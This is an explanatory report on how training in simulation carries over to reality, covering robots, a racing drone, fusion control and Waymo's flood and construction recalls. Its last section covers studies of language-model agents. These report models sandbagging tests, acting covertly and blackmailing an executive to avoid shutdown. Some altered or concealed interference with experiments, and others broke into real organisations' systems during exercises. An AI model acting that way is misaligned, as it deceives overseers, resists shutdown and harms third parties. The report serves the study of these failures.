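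The researchers then disturbed the real hand in ways they had never simulated. They put a rubber glove on it, tied two fingers together, covered it with a blanket and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform most turns and flips, though less well than usual. OpenAI presented these tests as demonstrations and did not report a success rate for each disturbance.

Even without disturbances, the best policy solved the cube in only two of ten trials on the hardest scrambles, and got at least halfway in six. It completed about 27 of 43 steps on average, compared with about 2 for a policy trained with ranges that the engineers had chosen by hand. Sensors inside the cube measured how its faces had turned, which made the task easier than working from cameras alone.

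The result is good evidence that varied practice can cover some unfamiliar disturbances, probably because a glove affects the hand in some of the same ways as a change in friction and finger size. It does not show that the hand was reliable, since it usually failed the full task even when undisturbed. In 2022, NVIDIA's DeXtreme project trained a cheaper four-fingered hand to turn a cube to requested orientations, using far less computing power. The project replaced much of OpenAI's expensive setup, but its task was easier because the cube had no moving faces.

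### Racing at the limit of control

A racing drone is always close to crashing. In 2023, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported on Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors, and it reached the speeds that human champions do. The team first trained its policy in a physics-based simulator.

The simulator was not accurate enough at these speeds, so the researchers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight around the track. They used the recordings to build two residual models, one for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and one for errors in the simulated forces. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator and put it back on the real drone. Fifty seconds was enough because the drone kept flying the same track, so the recordings covered nearly all the conditions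 it would encounter.

Swift won 15 of 25 races. If it were only as good as its opponents, it would still win at least 15 about one time in five, so the wins alone don't prove that it was better. Its fastest race time, about half a second ahead of the best human time, is stronger evidence of speed.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent. Its policy received no information about the opponent, and it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot can hit something, recover and fly on if the drone still works, but Swift had practised flying near the limit without any training in recovering from a crash. Its vision could also fail if the lighting changed, because it depended on the surroundings looking as they had when the researchers collected their data.

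Newer drones have surpassed Swift in some respects. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera. The competition's organisers ran that event, whereas Swift raced on a track its own developers had set up.

### Steering a plasma away from instability

The same approach works outside robotics. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in a magnetic field to produce nuclear fusion. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, heat leaks out, and the plasma can collapse suddenly enough to damage the machine. High pressure helps fusion but makes tearing instabilities more likely.

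In 2024, Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a controller to keep plasma from tearing at DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. Because simulating the full physics would be too slow, they trained a network on records of earlier experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller practised against this network by adjusting the heating beams and the plasma's shape. Its reward rose with pressure while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold. Above the threshold, it received a penalty that grew with the risk.

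On the real machine, a plasma under conventional control developed the instability and collapsed. A comparable plasma under the learned controller stayed stable because the controller reduced the heating and changed the plasma's shape when the predicted risk rose. The comparison includes only a handful of experiments, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

The main advantage over driving is that physicists at DIII-D have run many experiments that ended in tearing, so the learned simulator had plenty of examples of the danger. A future power plant could tolerate few such collapses and would therefore have few records of its own. Training its controller on data from a smaller machine would be a harder test of transfer than the one at DIII-D.

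### Where transfer worked and where it failed

Most of the clear successes used real data. ANYmal's simulated motors were modeled from measurements, Swift's corrections came from test flights, and the tokamak's whole simulator was built from data from past experiments. The six-legged robot used real data only after it was damaged. But real training data were not always necessary, since a robot running the policy of Lu and colleagues got up from an open floor in all 20 trials after the policy was trained in simulation. Still, HoST's designers found that real joint speeds differed noticeably from simulated ones and concluded they needed a better model of the motors.

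Robots also did better when engineers could write equations for the physics. A drone in the air touches nothing, and the remaining errors in its simulated aerodynamics were regular enough to learn from less than a minute of flight. The cube-solving hand had to handle many small contacts at once and did much worse. According to Bao and colleagues, even small errors in modeling the stiffness or friction of a contact can make a two-legged walking policy unstable.

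Fast feedback and recoverable mistakes make a policy look more reliable than it would be with one chance. Lu and colleagues allowed the robot 20 seconds to stand. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success and there was time for three independent attempts, the robot would succeed 87.5% of the time. Success rates for getting up are therefore weak evidence of how well a simulation-trained policy would handle an emergency that allows only one attempt, such as landing from a fall or braking a car in time to avoid a crash.

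Soft objects and people remain the weakest area. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may behave unexpectedly when something bends. They add that simulated people usually follow preset movements with simple reactions, so a policy can learn to exploit behaviour that real people don't show. Kim and colleagues' survey of robots that handle objects finds little formal support for safety in long tasks with a lot of contact, and too few benchmarks that test for it. In the fall trials, people mostly took part by pushing the robot. SafeFall's reward counts damage to the robot's head, hands and motors, but not harm to a person underneath it, even though the machine weighs 30 kg or more.

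Published success rates are probably also higher than typical ones, because a policy that never works outside the simulator rarely gets a paper of its own. HumanUP's five failures on a flat floor appear only in a comparison between variants, and a competing group reported HoST's poor result on the mat. Both results are more informative about transfer than another successful demonstration, as are the 22 failures under the ladder, which Lu and colleagues counted in their overall rate. Without that scene, they could have reported 73% instead of 63%.

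## Self-driving cars: from simulated hazards to public roads

Researchers can knock a robot over a hundred times to see whether its training carried over to real falls, but they can't test a self-driving car as freely on public roads, where its mistakes endanger other people. One of the fullest public records comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which simulates rare hazards on a large scale and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. One of Waymo's cars drove into floodwater in April 2026, after the company had published a simulated flood in February.

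### What the Waymo World Model generates

The Waymo World Model generates what a car's cameras and lidar, which measures distances with reflected laser light, would record on a drive that never happened. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo reasoned that a simulator trained only on the company's own road recordings would contain little about events its cars had never encountered. Ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so Waymo trained the model further to produce readings that match the images.

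Engineers can control the model in three ways. *Driving action control* lets them supply the car's movements, and the model generates the view that would follow. They can use this to see what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had acted differently. Waymo gives the example of checking whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. *Scene layout control* lets them set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. *Language control* lets them use a written request to change the weather or time of day, or to generate a whole scene. The model can also take a dashcam or phone video and generate what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place.

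The hazards in the announcement included a tornado, a fire, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof, a lion and an elephant. One scene showed a suburban cul-de-sac completely covered by stagnant floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

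The videos show that the model can generate a convincing picture of a flood. To teach a policy about floods, it would also have to get the consequences right, such as when the wheels lose their grip and when the car starts to float. If most of the flood videos in Genie 3's training data show vehicles that got through, the model could have the same bias towards safe endings that the Wisconsin researchers found with collisions. The model may also lack simulated radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) praises radar for working through heavy rain, but the company's announcement of the world model covers only camera and lidar output.

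Waymo wrote that the simulated scenes prepare its driving software for rare events and create a more rigorous safety benchmark, which could mean training, testing or both. In August it added that closed-loop simulation is essential for reinforcement learning, and that an automated critic checks millions of real miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones for bad driving. Waymo therefore seems to train its driving policy in simulation, but it did not list the hazards used in that training.

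### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo then recalled the driving software in 3,791 vehicles, reporting that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

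The car recognised the hazard but responded to it incorrectly. Its response had some justification, because most water on roads is shallow. Suppose that 2% of the flooded patches a car flags as possibly too deep are in fact too deep. If the car stops at every one, it blocks the road needlessly 49 times out of 50, but if it always continues slowly, it drives into deep water once in 50 times. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin made the opposite mistake, stopping for water and blocking traffic. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that drivers in the next lane were getting through without trouble.

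Waymo did not state in its announcement or its recall report whether it had trained the policy on simulated floods, so the evidence doesn't support counting the San Antonio accident as a failure of simulated training. If the policy had no such training, the accident is not evidence of how well such training carries over.

The published scene also differed considerably from the real one. In the cul-de-sac, still water covered everything, while the car in San Antonio met a flooded section of an otherwise passable road, with enough current to carry a car away. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car needs about 41 metres to brake to a stop from 40 mph, but only about 6 metres from 15 mph. A policy that had learned to stop at the edge of a flooded residential street would therefore have to decide to stop much earlier on a faster road. The real car did slow down, so late detection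 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related limits and map changes. This reduces how often the cars encounter floods but does not improve how they respond to them. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to explain it in an amended report.

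Waymo had to pause its service in Atlanta after another car drove into a flooded street despite the restrictions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Atlanta was one of five southern cities where Waymo paused service in May.

Heavy rain then flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck in the water, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One of them stopped with a passenger at a flooded junction, and staff moved it remotely only after half an hour of failed attempts. News reports don't make clear how many of the cars stopped because the software judged the water too deep, which would repeat the Austin mistake, and how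 many the water disabled, which would be closer to what happened in San Antonio.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day and again on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The policy is sensible, but it means that seven months after the accident, Waymo still dealt with severe flooding partly by keeping its cars away from it.

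### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Unlike severe floods, roadworks are part of ordinary driving, so rarity alone can't explain why Waymo's cars had trouble with them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 events on freeways. In six, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In the other seven, on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise a construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

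Giving too much priority to other hazards resembles the wrong defence that an agent can learn from adversarial training. If training heavily penalises collisions with traffic but rarely puts workers behind the cones, the agent may learn to treat a closed lane as a safe escape route. This is only one possible explanation, and Waymo did not link the defect to its training.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, and this time the remedy changed how the cars drove. New software improved their recognition of construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and slowed the cars whenever they might be inside one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help. It had suspended freeway trips in May, resumed them on 25 June, and finished updating its driverless cars by 29 June.

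The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It pointed out that these incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action in response to the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

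Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes while it was still developing the remedy, The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. AutoSpies' summary of the filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

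The June update did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. Waymo had more cars by the autumn, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that it had expanded its California service area in August. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether eleven incidents in about six weeks is a higher or lower rate per freeway mile than in the spring.

Two other recalls involve cars that stopped correctly but moved off too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop sign. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's software update failed, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

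The other recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. As AutoSpies describes the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle hidden behind a large obstruction. Moving forward would have been correct if the view had been the same at a junction with no officer, so the right action depended on remembering the signal.

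Engineers could rehearse both situations in simulation, but only if each scenario runs long enough. If it ends once the car has stopped for the bus, a policy that would have set off again two seconds later gets a perfect score. Similarly, a simulator that penalises only collisions would not penalise a car for driving through an empty construction zone, even though workers might have been there.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

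These recalls show mistakes the cars made, but not how safely they drive overall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Waymo says that over 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If this means one-thirteenth as many such crashes per mile, the reduction is about 92%.

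In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo counted the company's driverless car crashes per million miles and sorted them by type and severity. They used police records and mileage data to estimate human crash rates on similar roads in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had about 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's researchers have an interest in the outcome, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people don't report every crash. But underreporting makes human drivers look safer than they are, and small errors in the estimate are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

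Waymo tends to avoid bad weather, which could also make its record look better by comparison, since the human crash rates include driving in storms. The effect is probably small. If 1% of human driving took place in storms with five times the usual crash risk, leaving it out would lower the overall human crash rate by only about 4%.

Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also provides some independent evidence of improvement. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

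None of this shows how much simulation contributed. A Waymo car has lidar, radar and detailed maps. It never drives drunk or tired, remote staff can help it, and a separate onboard system checks each path it plans against physical limits and traffic laws. These advantages could account for most of the difference from human drivers even if the simulated hazards contributed nothing. The falling crash rate is also hard to attribute to simulation, because the hardware, maps and software all change as the fleet grows.

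Crash statistics also leave out many of the errors in the recalls. None of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they don't raise the crash rate. And 170 million miles is still too little driving to draw firm conclusions about the rarest outcomes. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about two deaths in 170 million miles of average human driving.

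### A simulated human as the benchmark

Developers can compare a robotaxi with a human driver under the same road and weather conditions by putting a simulated human in the same emergency. In June 2026 Waymo presented a virtual driver for this, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it likened to a crash-test dummy for behaviour (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). Such a benchmark helps identify emergencies that nobody could have escaped. If the simulated human also crashes, the robotaxi's crash is weaker evidence that its policy is at fault.

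In 2022, Waymo researchers ran a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver through a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. The model avoided 62.5% of them, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The company made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. It said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its model of an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened inquiries.

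The result depends on how closely the virtual driver matches a real one and on when the comparison starts. A model of how fast people brake can show what a good driver would do once a child has appeared, but not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly near a school. The benchmark also tests all of Waymo's driving software at once, so engineers can't tell how much of a good score came from simulated practice unless they also test a version trained without it.

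### Simulated collisions that improved predictions about real traffic

More direct evidence comes from an earlier study that predicted danger instead of driving a car. Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, aimed to estimate the chance that a car on a highway would collide with something 10 to 20 seconds later, which is early enough to warn a human driver to take over or to send the car another way.

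American drivers have about two collisions per million miles, so 1,000 real examples would take about 500 million miles of recordings. Predicting further ahead also requires more data, because the outcome depends increasingly on how attentive and aggressive the surrounding drivers are. Wulfe and colleagues therefore produced their own examples:

1. They built a statistical model of highway scenes that generates the vehicles' speeds, spacing and sizes and the drivers' traits. They then used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits such a model to the most dangerous scenes it has produced, and corrected for the extra danger with importance weights.
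2. They simulated each scene many times with imperfect drivers. The share of runs that ended in a collision gave the risk for that scene.
3. They trained a neural network on real and simulated data together, using *domain adaptation*. This pushes the network to rely on features that help with the prediction but don't reveal whether a scene is real or simulated.

Adding the simulated data improved the network's predictions of risk in real data. This supports the basic idea of rehearsal, since simulated collisions taught the network something useful about real traffic. The main weakness is that Wulfe and colleagues had no real driving data that included collisions. The improvement was therefore presumably in predicting warning signs, such as hard braking, which don't always occur in the same places as collisions.

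The simulated collisions also depended on assumptions about human error. Every tenth of a second, an attentive driver had a 5% chance of becoming distracted, and a distracted driver had a 30% chance of recovering. At those rates, drivers are distracted about one-seventh of the time, but the average lapse lasts only a third of a second, and only about 1 in 900 lasts two seconds or more. Someone reading a message can easily look away for longer than that, so the simulator probably produced too few phone-related collisions.

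A better estimate of risk also improves only the recognition of danger. The car in San Antonio had a warning and drove on.

### The missing comparison

To measure what simulated hazards add to real driving, engineers would have to train two copies of the same policy for the same amount of time. One copy would train on simulated floods and lane closures, and the other on ordinary simulated traffic. Both would then drive the same car on a closed track, with the same sensors, maps and onboard safety checks. The track would need real water of different depths and real cones in arrangements that neither copy had encountered in training. It would also need shallow puddles and cones beside an open lane, because otherwise a policy that stops for everything would get the best score.

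A test like this would be practical. If practice cut the share of wrong responses from 20% to 5%, about 75 independent trials per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Zhang and colleagues made a comparison like this for adversarial training, but only in simulation. The GIGAFLOW policy's tests were also simulated. The dense reinforcement learning trials used a real track, but they did not train the car itself.

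Waymo could run a cheaper version of this test with its own recordings. If it kept the sensor data from the San Antonio car's approach to the flood, it could replay the data to versions of the policy trained with and without simulated floods. The replay stays accurate until the policy acts differently from the real car, which is long enough to see whether the policy brakes to a stop instead of just slowing down. One flood would prove little. The 24 reported freeway incidents would be a more useful sample, although they are not all independent, because seven happened on the same day in the Bay Area.

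## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated situations

A language model is a neural network that writes text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools such as email, a code editor or a command line. The dangerous situations to simulate are ones where the agent could leak a file, hide a mistake or break into a computer. These are easier to simulate than a flood, because the agent observes little besides text and files. But the model was trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and how people test them, so the agent may infer that a situation is staged and act on that inference.

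### Building an office out of text

Some simulated workplaces run real software, cut off from the outside world. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes one called TheAgentCompany, a small software firm with working servers for code, chat, files and project management. Language models play the other employees, and a script gives the agent partial credit for each part of a task it completes.

*AutoBuddy* (2026) generates a simulated workplace from a company's business and headcount. It adds staff with dated roles and access rights, then creates events whose correct outcome a program can compute. The agent can read the resulting mail, chats, calendars and files and use mock research and business tools, but it doesn't see the correct outcome. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) generates simulated computers that each start with about 112 files and have about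 197 after a month of simulated work.

A language model can also stand in for the software itself. *OccuBench* (2026) writes this as

(s′, o) = f(s, a; c),

where s is the current state, a is the agent's action, s′ is the next state and o is what the agent sees in reply. The configuration c contains the rules, the available tools and the starting state, and the function f is a language model. If the model keeps track of the state only in the text in front of it, it could forget that it has already sold a hotel room. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) therefore stores the state and a record of everything the agent has seen, and instructs the model to consult them and to reproduce the real environment's errors.

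Training an agent in an environment simulated by a language model can work well. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained an agent on office tasks while another language model played the software and judged success. The agent then scored 64.7% on tasks involving two applications and 34.5% on tasks involving three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% after training in the benchmark's own software. In one example, the simulated calendar explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, while the benchmark's software gave only a fixed error message. The simulator's inaccuracy seems to have made it more useful for training. However, neither environment was a real office, and the researchers warn that simulated responses may differ from those in deployment.

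### A gap that depends on what the agent believes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that these agents face the same kinds of gap between simulation and reality as robots do, in what they observe, how they act, how the environment responds and what earns a reward. For example, real tools time out or return incomplete answers, and real users don't all write in English. In one study they cite, GPT-5's tool-use error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, because models often copied Chinese words into fields that required English.

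Suspicion of being tested is not one of their four gaps and doesn't fit easily into the usual definitions. The performance gap is the difference between one policy's results in two environments. An agent that behaves differently depending on whether it thinks a situation is real has, in effect, two policies, and a simulated test may measure only the one it uses when it suspects a test. Even if every simulated tool responded exactly as the real one would, an implausibly tidy inbox could still make the agent suspect a test.

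Tests can overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each closed-source developer's models, the newest scored highest.

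These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not how often it raises the question unprompted. Many of the test transcripts were also short question-and-answer exchanges, which resemble real work much less than a simulated office does.

Some models write in their reasoning, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

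Making simulations more realistic can solve only part of the problem, because an agent can also infer that a situation is probably staged from how rarely it occurs in reality. Suppose that agents face 1,000 staged opportunities for blackmail for every real one. Even if the staged ones are perfect copies, an agent that meets one of these opportunities should be 99.9% sure that it is staged. Practising a danger far more often than it occurs therefore gives the agent good reason to treat a real case as staged. Importance weights correct the engineers' averages but don't change these odds.

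### Anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the best-known attempt to train against deception and check how far the training carried over. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

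Researchers wrote a short set of principles, including a ban on covert actions and a duty to report conflicts to a human. They then trained OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on situations in which the assigned task conflicted with honesty or openness. The models first learned from examples of reasoning that applied the principles. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for following the principles without the text in their prompt.

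The 26 test evaluations, which included more than 180 environments, were deliberately unlike the training situations. In one, the agent found a document saying that a model that did too well in chemistry would not be deployed, and o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Across the tests, the rate of covert actions fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into it, although further probing still found misbehaviour.

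The training transferred substantially between simulated situations, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was being tested and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Test awareness could explain the whole drop in covert action only if o3 recognised the test in about 97% of the runs in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. That share is high but possible, since the most tempting situations may also look the most staged. Most likely, the training did improve the models' behaviour, and 0.4% understates how often they would act covertly in real use.

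Researchers may soon be unable to tell from a model's reasoning whether it thinks it is being tested. A follow-up study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined models that reason about how someone will judge or reward them. The version on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that late in one training run this reasoning became so elaborate that the researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in a test. A model could also correctly recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the test rewards, for example by concluding that it should obey even dangerous instructions.

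### Practising the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested models as agents with access to the email of a fictional company. The agent learned from the email that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. A chart reproduced by Simon Willison gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, so these rates don't measure how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

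In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent with a strong goal could reach it unethically, and trained the model on responses in which the agent chose not to. They then measured how often the model still misbehaved in three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token in the table is a word or part of one.

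| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action, in situations much like the test, removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Adding the reasons for the action to the examples removed most of it. But training on situations close to the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

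Training on the advice conversations worked just as well with less than a twentieth of the material, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools or handling emails, so they look nothing like the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the written principles that Anthropic calls its constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

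Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Similarly, the simulated humanoid learned to cope with every pose that had once made it fall, but still fell from others. The rate at which Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test also rose to 80%, so it may have scored well partly because it recognized the test, although these figures don't prove it.

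Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure had a related cause. The older models had trained mainly on chat, and they seem to have treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

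Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of this work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in other situations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model sets up a situation for another, to simulate an AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed it in 11.

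Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some of the models, so these counts can't be used to rank the models or predict rates in real use. They do show that a perfect score on one dilemma is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

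### Taking a real system for an exercise

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as staged. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three Anthropic models that attempted capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises left the models able to reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

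All three models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise, but they responded differently as evidence to the contrary appeared:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its planned step would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and it took the outside systems that later responded for scripted actors.
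- An unreleased research model assumed that its targets were simulated for most of its run, then noticed that one had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found these six, or about one in 23,500. A model therefore had very good reason to believe the prompt at the start of a run. Two of the models went wrong by continuing to treat the run as an exercise after the evidence had changed. Mythos 5's argument from the date was especially weak, because a model in real use will always see dates later than its training data.

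Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That assessment is fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

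An agent can act safely without being certain whether its target is real. If the harm of breaking into a real company is 1,000 times the benefit of completing an exercise, the agent should stop as soon as the chance that the target is real exceeds about 0.1%. An agent that cautious might abandon many legitimate exercises, because a good exercise looks real. Engineers can avoid this conflict by listing the systems in scope, which Anthropic thinks might have prevented the incidents, and by checking that the environment is sealed.

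### Where the comparison with robots stops

SafeFall's landing policy does not represent whether it is in a simulation, so if it lands badly on a real floor, the cause is a difference in the physics or the sensor readings. A robot could learn to behave differently in simulation and reality only if it could tell them apart from its sensor readings. For instance, a camera-guided policy trained on both simulated and real images could learn a separate response to each. Domain adaptation, as in Wulfe and colleagues' collision predictor, is meant to prevent this.

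Domain randomisation varies the simulations used in training to try to make reality look like one more of them. This helps a robot, because the right way to land or brake is the same in simulation and in reality. A language-model agent that treats reality as one more simulation is safe only if it behaves in simulations as it should in reality. But a capture-the-flag exercise rewards the agent for breaking into computers, which would usually be wrong outside the exercise.
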